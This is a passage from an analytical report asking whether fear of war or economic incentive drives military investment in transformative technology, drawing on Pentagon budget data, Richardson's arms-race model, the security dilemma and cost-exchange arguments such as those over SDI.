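# Why militaries invest in transformative technology: the threat of war and economic incentive compared

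## What has to be explained, and what the two answers mean

Armed forces are among the world's largest funders of research. In fiscal year (FY) 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) devoted $143.3 billion to research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the department's annual line-by-line listing. Most of the money goes to developing or improving particular weapons. Some pays for devices that nobody yet knows how to build, and a little goes to science with no stated use.

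States' investment in transformative military technology has two competing explanations. One is fear of war, or of a rival getting a decisive weapon first. The other is economic, which can mean getting the same security for less money, raising national growth, or providing income to the firms, laboratories and politicians that depend on the spending. Forecasts of military research depend on how much weight each explanation gets, because a state that funds research out of fear should cut back when the fear passes, while one that funds it to save on soldiers' wages has less reason to.

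In this report, a transformative technology is one that changes how wars are fought or how an economy works, as radar and the digital computer did. A better engine for an existing fighter does not qualify. Speculative research is research that someone pays for before anyone can show that it will work or what use it will have. Much speculative research fails, and an army can acquire a transformative technology without funding such research by buying it ready-made from a commercial firm.

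### Cautious buyers

Militaries are odd buyers of speculative research. In *Defense innovation at any (out of control) cost?*, the economist Bellais (2009) described armed services that promote technologies they know and already have a doctrine for, and that resist anything requiring a change in their missions or organisation. Managers at a large contractor likewise prefer to keep improving systems the firm has mastered, because a disruptive technology may make its portfolio obsolete and has no proven market to show investors. Bellais called the result the "follow-on imperative", a term he took from James Kurth. Each generation of a weapon leads to the next, at rising cost and for shrinking gains, and nobody asks whether the force still needs it. In 2006 the United States, Britain and France spent more than three-quarters of their defence research and development (R&D) money on development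 rather than research.

This caution is reasonable, because a service that stakes its budget on an immature device may go to war without a working one. Bellais argued that forces short of money become even more cautious because they cannot afford a failure.

Yet the same services pay for research that may not be useful for decades, if ever. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, a guide for congressional staff, quoted the Pentagon's definition of basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money goes to universities. By Sargent's figures, the Pentagon provides 47% of all federal research funding to universities in computer and information sciences and 59% in electrical and electronic engineering. The services are thus among the main funders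 of the science behind the unfamiliar equipment they distrust. According to Bellais, the services say they do this because mastering new technology protects them from strategic surprise. The two explanations differ over whether that is the real reason, or the only one.

### What the research budget buys

The Pentagon classifies research, development, test, and evaluation (RDT&E) by how close the work is to a weapon in service. The table pairs Department of War figures with descriptions condensed from Sargent.

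| Code | Category | What it pays for | FY2025, $ billion | Share of FY2025 | Share of FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Fundamental study with no product in mind | 2.7 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Study of ways to meet a recognised military need | 6.2 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and experimental prototypes that show a technology is feasible | 9.8 | 6.8% | 5.1% |
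| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Trials of prototypes in realistic conditions | 35.7 | 24.9% | 30.2% |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production | 23.9 | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, upkeep of laboratories, studies | 12.7 | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for full production | 51.4 | 35.9% | 38.6% |

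A software category, 6.8, makes up about 0.6% in both years, and a separate fund for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme makes up the remaining 5% of the 2027 request.

Officials group 6.1 to 6.3 as "science and technology". That group received 20.7% of RDT&E in 1998, by Sargent's count, and 13% in 2025, and would receive 7.5% under the 2027 request. Basic research would also shrink in dollars, from $2.7 billion to $2.1 billion, while total RDT&E would grow 2.4 times to $343.7 billion. Congress may not approve that total. The Congressional Research Service explains that it combines ordinary appropriations with mandatory money that the department wants Congress to provide through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. The mandatory part is $124.9 billion, and none of it is for basic or applied research.

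An explanation that fits one end of this table may not fit the other. Work under 6.7 already has a user, a contractor and a weapon whose faults the crews can list, while work under 6.1 may have only a professor and a grant officer. The official definition of 6.3 allows for both motives, since projects there demonstrate the "general military utility or cost reduction potential" of a technology.

The codes are still an imperfect guide to which work is speculative. Bellais complained that the Pentagon launches major programmes before their technologies are mature, so the later categories, though labelled development, include a fair amount of speculative work. Sargent charted the budget of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) when weighing revolutionary against incremental research. The agency received $4.4 billion in 2024, about 3% of RDT&E.

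### The military share of American research

Defence once paid for a far larger share of American research than it does now. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, put the federal government's share of all American R&D funding at 54% in 1953, 67% at its peak in 1964 and 21% in 2019. Figures in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) put the federal share at about 19% in 2024, when business paid for about 75%. Federal R&D funding more than doubled in real terms between 1960 and 2019, but business funding grew to more than 15 times its 1960 level. As a share of GDP, federal R&D funding fell from 1.86% in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024.

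Defence's share of federal R&D funding was 85% in 1955, 50% in 1965 after the space programme had grown, 69% in 1986 and 53% in 2024, according to the same centre's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026). Multiplying that share by the federal share of all American R&D implies that defence paid for roughly half of American R&D in 1960 and pays for roughly a tenth today. Sargent and Gallo found that American defence R&D fell from 36% of the world's R&D in 1960 to 3.1% in 2019.

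War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon used to drive innovation but must now court and adapt commercial innovation. That is truer of development than of basic research, of which the federal government still funded 40.6% in 2024, more than any other source, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists. A general can now wait for a company to develop a technology and then buy it, which was seldom possible in 1960. Any explanation of military research today therefore has to account for why a service would pay early for what the market may supply later.

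### Four accounts

The two explanations become easier to test once the economic one is split up. That gives four accounts in all.

According to the threat account, states fund speculative research because they fear war, defeat or an unexpected technical advance by a rival. For example, a government might hear that a hostile neighbour has moved its best physicists to a closed town. It cannot tell what they are making or whether it will work, but it opens its own laboratory in case the work succeeds.

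On the cost-of-security account, states fund research to get the same deterrence or fighting power with less money, labour or supply. This can be true even when the enemy is real. For example, an army that guards a long border with 40,000 soldiers might pay for sensors and unmanned aircraft in the hope of guarding it with 10,000.

On the national-economy account, governments invest in military technology to promote growth and home industries, and defence is the accepted reason for the spending. A legislature that would refuse chip makers a subsidy may approve the same sum in a defence bill. The economic motive need not be hidden. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked for permanent federal support of science in a report that, as Sargent and Gallo recount, promised jobs, higher wages and shorter hours along with defence against aggression.

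Under the domestic-interest account, contractors, armed services, laboratories and legislators keep the money flowing for their own benefit. In 2015, Sargent notes, a coalition of companies, research universities and associations called for science and technology to receive 20% of RDT&E, at a time when it received 18.8%. Its members stood to collect some of the difference. (They may also have been right about the policy, since the account concerns motives and leaves the merits open.)

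"Economic incentive" therefore covers the cost-of-security, national-economy and domestic-interest accounts, in which the gains go respectively to the defence budget, the country at large, and particular groups within it. These interests can conflict. If a cheap missile makes an expensive bomber unnecessary, the treasury gains and the bomber's manufacturer loses, so a finding that "economics matters" is of little use unless it specifies who gains. Stated reasons are of limited help in separating economic incentive from the threat of war, because a general who fears an attack and a contractor who wants an order will both talk about the enemy.

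### Deterrence belongs to both sides

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. The threat of war creates the need for deterrence, but price strongly influences how a state meets that need, even though writers tend to attribute deterrence to fear.

Suppose a neighbour would gain $10 billion by seizing a province, so the defender needs forces that would make the attempt cost more than that. A large army would do this for $3 billion a year. A smaller force with a new missile would do it for $2 billion a year, after $4 billion of research. The research would pay for itself in four years, ignoring interest, so a finance minister would approve it. If the neighbour no longer wants the province, neither force is worth having. If the neighbour remains just as dangerous but soldiers' wages fall until the large army costs $2 billion a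 year, the missile is no longer worth developing.

The threat account and the cost-of-security account can therefore both be true of the same purchase. They disagree about whether danger or relative price has more effect on research spending. Economists have built formal models of both accounts. Sargent and Gallo's remark that American technology has for 70 years offset the size and geographic advantages of potential adversaries fits either one. The United States may have feared those larger forces, or it may have found research cheaper than matching them soldier for soldier.

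Price is almost irrelevant in one case, when a rival's research might produce a weapon that no quantity of existing arms could counter. The defender then has no cheaper substitute to consider, so only the threat account can explain the investment. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often states have really been in that position, rather than just believing or saying they were.

### Level, change and choice

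People who argue about military research often mix up three questions: why total spending is high, why it rises and falls, and why the money goes to one technology and not another.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Inflation-Adjusted Federal Budget Authority for R&D Totals $151 Billion in FY 2025* (2024) illustrates the difference between a high level of spending and a change in that level. In constant 2017 dollars, American defence R&D fell from $45 billion in 1961 to $36 billion in 1975 and 1976, then doubled to $74 billion by 1987. Fear of the Soviet Union is an obvious possible explanation for the doubling, but it does much less to explain why spending in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved, was $55 billion, well above the 1961 level. Other threats, more expensive technology or the people whose salaries depended on the spending may have kept it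 high.

Some apparent changes in spending reflect changes in definition. The series drops from $81 billion in 2016 to $57 billion in 2017, largely because federal statisticians adopted a narrower definition of development and stopped counting category 6.7 as R&D. Under the current definition, only $96.7 billion of the $148.1 billion of RDT&E in 2024 counts as R&D. People therefore cite two very different totals for "military research", and comparisons between years before 2017 and later ones need care.

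The choice among technologies is a third question, separate from the level of spending and its swings. The US Army's request for advanced technology development falls by about a quarter between 2026 and 2027, but the line for defence against small drones rises from $7.8 million to $156.5 million, while the line for the next generation of combat vehicles drops from $308 million to $118 million. A theory of total spending could not have predicted these shifts within it. The three questions may well have different answers. Domestic interests could keep spending high while threats cause the swings and prices determine which projects are funded, and evidence for one of these claims would not count against the others.

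### General AI as a case of choice

Whether armed forces will pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a question about choice. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The term became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

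Definitions of AGI still vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive components, so excelling at one cannot make up for lacking the rest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also works from a list of human cognitive abilities. Both require breadth, which most military software lacks because its buyers want one job done reliably.

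A provision Congress passed in December 2025 uses the term "AGI" without defining it, although it defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The provision, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), orders the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must analyse technologies that could enable AGI, including frontier models, agentic algorithms and brain-inspired chips, and assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. Its report is due by January 31, 2027.

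Few military programmes will be labelled AGI, so the looser category of AGI-relevant capability is more useful. It covers abilities that would bring AGI closer, such as general reasoning, long-horizon planning or automated research. A program that recognises one class of submarine from its sound performs a narrow military function, however well it works, because little of it would carry over to another task. A system that could plan the supply of an unfamiliar campaign from written orders, detect when the plan was failing and repair it would be AGI-relevant, even if the army paid for it only to reduce the number of supply clerks.

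## Models in which the threat of war drives research

A government that fears its neighbour might only buy more of the rifles it already has. To explain speculative research, the threat account must also show why fear would lead a government to fund it. The oldest formal model of military competition does not show this, but it does explain how each country's fear increases the other's.

### Richardson's arms race

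Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces how those equations came to organise the study of arms races after they reached a wide audience in 1960, seven years after Richardson's death. They describe two countries, A and B, whose levels of arms are x and y:

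dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. Country A adds arms in proportion (k) to B's stock. It sheds them in proportion (a) to its own stock, because arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them. It also adds arms at a constant rate (g), whatever B does. The corresponding terms for B are l, b and h. Richardson called k and l defence coefficients, a and b fatigue, and g and h grievances.

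Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Then x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b, and putting the second expression into the first gives A's resting level:

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

B's equilibrium level of arms is (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The two countries settle at their equilibrium levels only if ab exceeds kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is larger, each round of reaction is bigger than the one before and arms grow exponentially. Richardson thought such growth could end in war, though Smith notes that it could also end in bankruptcy.

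In the table below, a and b are both 1. The second column gives each country's resting level when g and h are both 10. In the last two columns, A's g has doubled to 20 and B's h stays at 10.

| k and l | Each side at first | A after its g doubles | B after A's g doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 77.8 | 72.2 |

If neither side reacted to the other's arms, each would hold 10 units. If k and l are both 0.5, each side holds 20. If both are 0.8, each holds 50, of which 40 exist only because the other side is armed. When the two sides are identical, as here, each side's arms settle at the no-reaction level multiplied by 1/(1 − k). *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) discusses the same expression as an arms-race multiplier.

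Whether the multiplier supports the threat account depends on what goes into g. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, described the constant terms as "grievances and ambitions" that make a country arm even when nobody threatens it. The algebra is the same even if the grievance has nothing to do with B, such as a legislator's wish to keep a shipyard open.

Suppose a lobby of shipbuilders doubles A's g when k and l are 0.8. B's arms rise from 50 to 72, although nothing has changed inside B. A's arms rise by about 28, of which 10 come directly from the lobby and 18 from A's response to B's new arms. A's admirals can now point to a real build-up in B. In such a race, domestic interest starts the increase and fear then enlarges it, so a finding that two countries react to each other would not establish that threat started the spending.

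Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total and got almost a straight line, as the model predicts. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the plot, which has only four points. Smith raises a more serious problem than the small sample, which is that spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry were pushing it up regardless of the enemy, or if both sides were responding to a third country.

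Later statistical work has given the model only limited support. Smith reports that India and Pakistan fitted the pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but that the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Dunne and colleagues report that even for the Cold War, the evidence of an arms race is ambiguous and depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the equations.

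The variable x can represent more than the number of weapons. Smith mentions the accuracy of missiles and the old contest between castle design and siege equipment, so x could stand for research effort. However, the model is less suited to transformative technology. As Smith summarises, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator pointed out that Richardson implicitly assumed constant or declining returns to arms. If a new technology brings increasing returns, the leader pulls further ahead in it and the weaker side has reason to try something entirely different, but Richardson's equations do not predict when a country will do that.

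### Research as insurance

In Richardson's model, countries respond to arms they can see. A government worried about what a rival may be developing has to act before there are any weapons to count, and the usual argument for doing so is that research is a form of insurance.

Suppose that defeat in a major war would cost a country $5 trillion, and that a research project would cut the chance of defeat by half a percentage point. The expected saving is 0.005 × $5 trillion, or $25 billion, and a government that cares only about average outcomes should pay up to that sum. The project can be worth this much even if it will probably fail. If it has one chance in ten of working, and success would cut the chance of defeat by five percentage points, the average cut is still half a point.

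This reasoning favours speculative work over improvements to existing weapons. A slightly better engine will rarely decide a war, so it changes the probability of defeat very little. Speculative work also has to start early, because a government that sees danger coming can order more of the aircraft it already builds but cannot complete twenty years of physics research in time. Even a failed project may be informative, since if good scientists find that a weapon cannot work, their government has less reason to fear that a rival will build it.

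The US government has made this argument an agency's mission. DARPA, created in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, describes itself as a commitment to "never again face a strategic technical surprise". DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a current call for proposals, excludes research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements". Applicants must offer revolutionary advances, and reviewers judge whether the work could "create or prevent technological surprise". DARPA's budget for FY2026 is $4.3 billion. If defeat would cost $5 trillion, lowering the probability of defeat by a tenth of a percentage point would more than justify that budget.

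Figures like these can justify almost any research. On the same assumptions, each hundredth of a percentage point is worth $500 million, but nobody can estimate the effect of an untried technology on a hypothetical war to within even a whole point. Experience does little to correct the estimate, because if no surprise comes, it is hard to tell whether the research prevented one or there was never one to prevent.

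A government can better limit the value it assigns to its projects if it considers them all together. If the total chance of a $5 trillion defeat is 3%, then complete protection is worth $150 billion, and at most six projects can each remove half a percentage point. An advocate who presents one project at a time can ignore that limit. Removing half a point is worth up to $25 billion, but a project is worth that much only if there is no cheaper way to get the same protection. If hardened shelters would remove the same half point for $2 billion, the research is worth no more than $2 billion for that purpose.

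The American debate over the hydrogen bomb turned on the size of the probability. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recounts that supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Both camps could have accepted the same arithmetic. (People who want their country to reach AGI before a rival does make a similar argument.)

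A government also needs enough money for research to work as insurance. Setter and Tishler (2007) modelled a decision-maker who splits a fixed budget between the quantity of a weapon and its quality. They assumed that the benefit of research follows an S-shaped curve. The first sums pay for laboratories and training and add little fighting power, the next bring rapid gains, and eventually the gains taper off. Since money for research is taken from equipment, a small research programme leaves a military with less equipment and little improvement in quality. In their model, the best policy is therefore to spend nothing on advanced research unless the budget exceeds a certain level, and in that case to spend a sizable sum at once.

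When Setter and Tishler added technological uncertainty, they found that small and large countries should be willing to fund highly uncertain work, while medium-sized countries should prefer mature technology. They also found that long programmes justify bold early spending, because the government can adjust once the first results are in.

The model does not include an enemy. Advanced research starts abruptly once the defence budget passes the threshold. Fear of war could raise the budget that far, but so could strong economic growth. A sudden jump in research spending is therefore weaker evidence of fear than it seems.

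### The security dilemma

When one country funds military research to protect itself, another country may want protection from that research. In a *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018) to a House subcommittee, DARPA's director traced the agency's mission to President Eisenhower's commitment that the United States would be "the initiator of strategic technological surprise". A foreign defence minister who read that would have good reason to ask for a similar agency.

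The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no higher authority to protect them acquire power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Jervis defined the dilemma as the fact that many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make other states less so. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

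Jervis found a candid example in a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built lines, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and gained nothing, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. It therefore concluded that Britain would do better to build. Jervis noted that the memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

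In Richardson's terms, the dilemma means that k and l can be large even when neither side wants anything from the other. Richardson thought that much of what people blame as aggressive intention is "really only defensiveness", and his equations allow a race between two satisfied countries. If a and b are again 1, k and l are 1.2, and g and h are −10, each country would disarm if left alone. Both disarm if each starts with 40 units of arms, but both arm without limit if each starts with 60, although their intentions are the same in both cases.

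Research probably worsens the dilemma more than railways did. Outsiders can see a railway and which way it runs. But a laboratory that studies how to defend against a new poison has to make some of it, and outsiders may see only that the laboratory is making poison. Secrecy then hides the evidence that might have reassured them.

How strongly a country must respond to a threat depends on what it would suffer by waiting. Jervis argued that states able to survive a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". They can watch what a rival does and arm later. Insurance is worth most to a country that cannot wait, which is one reason a small state beside a strong one might fund research that a remote and powerful state could safely postpone.

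The dilemma also lowers the value of the insurance. If a project cuts the chance of defeat by half a percentage point but the rival's response adds back three-tenths of a point, the net benefit is $10 billion instead of $25 billion, and a stronger response could make it negative. According to Jervis, statesmen who overlook this effect think arming costs only money, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and buy more. But restraint can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, British leaders who were aware of the dilemma treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis judged that their policy helped to destroy Europe.

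### Creative insecurity

A government that decides it needs new technology still has to overcome resistance from those who would lose by it. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of why some countries innovate more than others centres on this resistance. In the introduction to his 2016 book, quoted in Georgia Tech's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), he wrote that scientific and technical progress creates winners and losers, and that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation".

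Opponents of a new technology use politics because they expect to lose in the market. A canal owner cannot match a railway's speed but may persuade a parliament to refuse it a licence. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, list other methods, including import restrictions, monopolies and safety standards set too high for a newcomer to meet. They cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Governments could counter the resistance by funding research and education and by connecting scientists with investors and manufacturers, but a government that depends on the opponents' support has little reason to try.

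In his slides *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor describes two ways a foreign threat can lead to innovation. A threatened country may need technology to make its own weapons, or it may need exports that earn the foreign currency to import strategic goods. In both cases, blocking innovation puts the whole country at risk, so those who lose from innovation find fewer allies in opposing it.

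Taylor called the condition that produces this result "creative insecurity". A review of the book, also titled *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), defines it as "perceiving more threats from external hazards than from domestic rivals". The difference between the two matters more than the amount of foreign danger. A country with a hostile neighbour and a recent civil war may innovate little, because each faction fears that new industries will enrich the others. Taylor rates countries on a scale from mainly domestic to mainly external threat. Strikes, economic inequality and recent civil war move a country towards the domestic end, while recent foreign conflicts and dependence on imported food and energy move it towards the external end. The book's main cases include Taiwan and Israel, which became strong innovators, and Mexico, which did not. By Taylor's own account, these cases show that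 the theory is plausible but do not prove it, and the main evidence comes from statistical comparisons between countries.

The theory may explain why armed forces are cautious buyers. Bellais described services and contractors that prefer the next version of a familiar weapon, and such groups typically lose from innovation. The theory predicts that they will get their way when the country feels safe and make concessions when it feels threatened. A threat should therefore change what the research budget buys as well as its size, moving money from upgrades towards work that could make existing weapons obsolete.

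Taylor argues that domestic interests obstruct research, whereas in the domestic-interest account they sustain it. Both can be true of the same contractor, which may lobby for a larger research budget but against any project that threatens its own product.

Milner and Solstad extended the argument from single countries to the international system. They argued that when power is spread among several states instead of concentrated in one or two, every government has more reason to fear falling behind, so new technology should spread faster everywhere. They study the adoption of existing technology, because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. They quote Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten. A government in that position can copy machines that already work. Fear gives a government reason to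 fund speculative research mainly when its country is near the technological frontier, or when nobody will sell it what it needs.

Threats other than war can also drive research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which supported American semiconductor research, is a mixed case. Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025) identify the growing fear that the United States could lose access to foreign chips as a central motive. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called the act "foremost a national security initiative" and pointed to the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. The act also subsidised a domestic industry, as the national-economy account would predict. Taylor allows for non-human threats, such as climate change, so evidence for creative insecurity would not be evidence that fear of war in particular drives innovation.

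### Perceived and exaggerated threats

Taylor's theory depends on perceived threats, and the 2017 review objects that historians may disagree about how threatened a country felt at a given time. A researcher who already knows that a country innovated might be inclined to judge its fears as strong. The reviewer adds that the danger must be serious but fairly distant to drive research. An army expecting invasion next spring will spend everything on immediate defence, since research that takes fifteen years to mature cannot help it. Research might then rise with danger up to a point and fall beyond it, in which case a simple correlation between threat and research would understate the effect of fear.

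A model can reasonably rely on perceived threat because, as Jervis pointed out, decision-makers act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real one. Britain and France both faced Germany between the wars, but France felt more threatened and kept a larger army. But researchers have to measure this fear from separate evidence, such as intelligence estimates or private letters, because inferring it from the spending it is supposed to explain would be circular.

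A harder problem is that those who benefit from the spending can help create the fear. A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation argues that American leaders exaggerate dangers to win support for ambitious foreign policies. Over time these policies create organisations with a stake in them, above all the national security agencies, which inflate threats to protect their own position. New politicians then repeat the warnings because doing so seems safe or because they have come to believe them.

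Taylor anticipated the suggestion that a government could promote science by frightening its citizens. According to Jonathan Clements in *The Elephant in the Room*, Taylor answered that an informed public soon sees through an invented enemy. Clements found this faith "touching". The answer seems weakest for military research, because the public cannot inspect a rival's secret laboratory and often cannot inspect its own government's evidence. Even a false alarm that lasts only a few years, like the supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960, may start programmes that then acquire contractors and defenders.

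A programme begun in response to a false alarm supports the threat account if officials honestly misread a rival's intentions, because fear still caused the programme. If a contractor or an armed service spread the alarm to win an order, the legislators who voted for the money may still have been afraid, but the domestic-interest account explains why they were.

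## Models in which cost and gain drive research

A government may invest in military technology to pay less for the forces it already knows it needs, to help its electronics industry, or to please the towns that build its tanks. The first motive is the easiest to write as a formula, and the formula shows why that motive is so hard to distinguish from fear of war.

### When research pays for itself

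Suppose a country needs D units of defence, each costing c. A unit could be a brigade kept ready for twenty years. A research project that costs K has a probability p of producing a technology that would save a share s of the bill. A government that cares only about average outcomes should fund the project if

p × s × c × D > K

Without the technology, the country would pay c × D. The project would save s × c × D if it succeeds, so the expected saving is p × s × c × D. In the table below, p is 0.2, s is 0.5 and K is $10 billion.

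| Situation | Units needed (D) | Cost per unit (c) | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| The threat grows | 150 | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Soldiers become dearer | 100 | $1.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Both | 150 | $1.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| The threat disappears | 0 | $1.5 billion | 0 |

The project initially just breaks even. Either a more dangerous neighbour or a pay rise for the army would make it worth funding, and each alone would raise the expected saving by $5 billion. Together they would raise it by $12.5 billion. The $2.5 billion beyond their separate effects arises only because the extra soldiers also receive the higher pay, so it can't be attributed to either motive alone.

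For a single project, then, there may be no answer to whether fear or cost was the cause. Over a longer period, the two can be told apart if D and c move separately. When a country ends conscription, for example, it has to pay market wages, so c jumps although no enemy has changed. (Conscripts look cheap to a finance ministry because the civilian wages they give up never appear in the defence budget.) Changes in the size of the army also help to distinguish the two causes. A government facing more danger will usually want more of its existing forces while it waits for the research, whereas one facing higher wages will want fewer soldiers. Research that grows as the army shrinks therefore looks more like a response to cost.

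The formula does not discount future savings. A country pays K now and collects the saving later, and at 3% interest a dollar saved in twenty years is worth about 55 cents today. If the $15 billion saving in the table came in twenty years, it would be worth $8.3 billion today, and the project would fail the test. A government that wants only to save money should therefore be wary of research whose savings are decades away.

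Setter and Tishler accept that scientific discoveries either succeed or fail, but argue that most R&D programmes can end anywhere between total failure and great success. For these programmes, p × s is better read as the average share saved. They also assume that each further gain in quality costs more than the last, partly because a country has a limited number of trained researchers. The last improvements in a project may therefore cost more than they save, even if the project as a whole pays for itself.

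Price trends are awkward for this account. According to Reilly, in *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs*, American defence prices outpaced general inflation by a factor of 1.3 between 1947 and 2020, which would raise c and make research more attractive. But according to Bellais, the cost of defence R&D has grown 4% a year in real terms since the 1970s, a rate at which K doubles in about eighteen years. If both figures are roughly right, fewer projects should have passed the test over time, unless they promised bigger savings or countries needed more defence.

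A service's incentive to look for savings also depends on who keeps the money. The political scientists Harvey Sapolsky and Eugene Gholz observed in *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that the services and contractors supported cheaper purchasing because they expected lower unit costs to increase demand for weapons and leave the budget intact. A service that halves the price of a missile and buys twice as many saves the treasury nothing, but it has little reason to look for savings if the treasury takes them all.

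### The cost-exchange ratio

How much a new weapon saves depends on what the enemy does about it. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel one dollar of the other side's spending. If an attacker can add a missile for $20 million and the defender needs $60 million of interceptors to stop it, the defender's ratio is 3, and an attacker with only a third of the defender's money can keep up. If better research brings the interceptors down to $10 million, the ratio is 0.5 and adding missiles becomes a losing business. (Defenders who fire expensive missiles at the cheap drones of 2026 face the same arithmetic.)

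The ratio became famous in the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that President Reagan began and critics called Star Wars. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, spoke to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the speech's strategic argument, and Time reported that Nitze set two conditions for a missile defence. It had to survive a direct attack, since otherwise it would be a tempting target for a first strike, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences must be cheaper than adding offensive weapons. If it were not cost-effective, Nitze said, each side would look for ways to overwhelm the other's defences and set off a dangerous new round of the arms race.

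The words "at the margin" exclude money already spent. A defence might cost $100 billion to set up and then stop each additional missile for $10 million. Its average cost per missile stopped would be very high, but an attacker who had to pay $20 million for each new missile would still gain nothing by building more. In a press clipping from the period, which the Reagan Library (2025) has put online, the test is instead that overwhelming the defence must cost the Soviets more than maintaining it costs the United States. This test is easier to pass because a system can be cheap to maintain but very expensive to enlarge.

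Nobody could measure the ratio for SDI, since neither the defences nor the means of defeating them existed. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the defence. Heritage, which favoured SDI, replied that technology and costs change. Both sides had an interest in the estimate, but Heritage's general point is sound and applies to all speculative research, since such research often aims to change the ratio. Nitze accordingly made his test a condition for deployment, which left the government free to keep studying technologies that failed it.

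A cost test can still influence research if officials apply it early. According to the clipping, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, expected that the government could decide on deployment by the early 1990s. One person quoted in it feared that Abrahamson's determination to prove the idea practical would force him to cut money for promising technologies that were not ready.

Cost exchange affects the investment condition by changing s. If a rival can cheaply undo half of what a new weapon saves, s falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the expected saving at the starting point falls to $5 billion. Wealth also matters because a country with twice its rival's income can afford a cost-exchange ratio of 2 while spending the same share of its income as the rival.

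Nuclear weapons are the standard example of cheap deterrence, and Eisenhower's New Look policy relied on them to hold down the cost of conventional forces. The idea persisted into the 1980s. In a personal note of February 1985, later published by the State Department, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote that a government that really wanted a smaller defence budget should build more nuclear weapons, because they were "cheap as a means of defense compared to conventional weaponry". After the 1986 summit in Iceland, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied what the United States would need if ballistic missiles were eliminated, including much stronger air defences. A document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* describes the result as an "enormous and really quite unachievable cost". The Chiefs had their own reasons for wanting to keep their missiles,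 so Dam's private note is perhaps better evidence that officials saw nuclear weapons as a way to save money.

### Machines for soldiers

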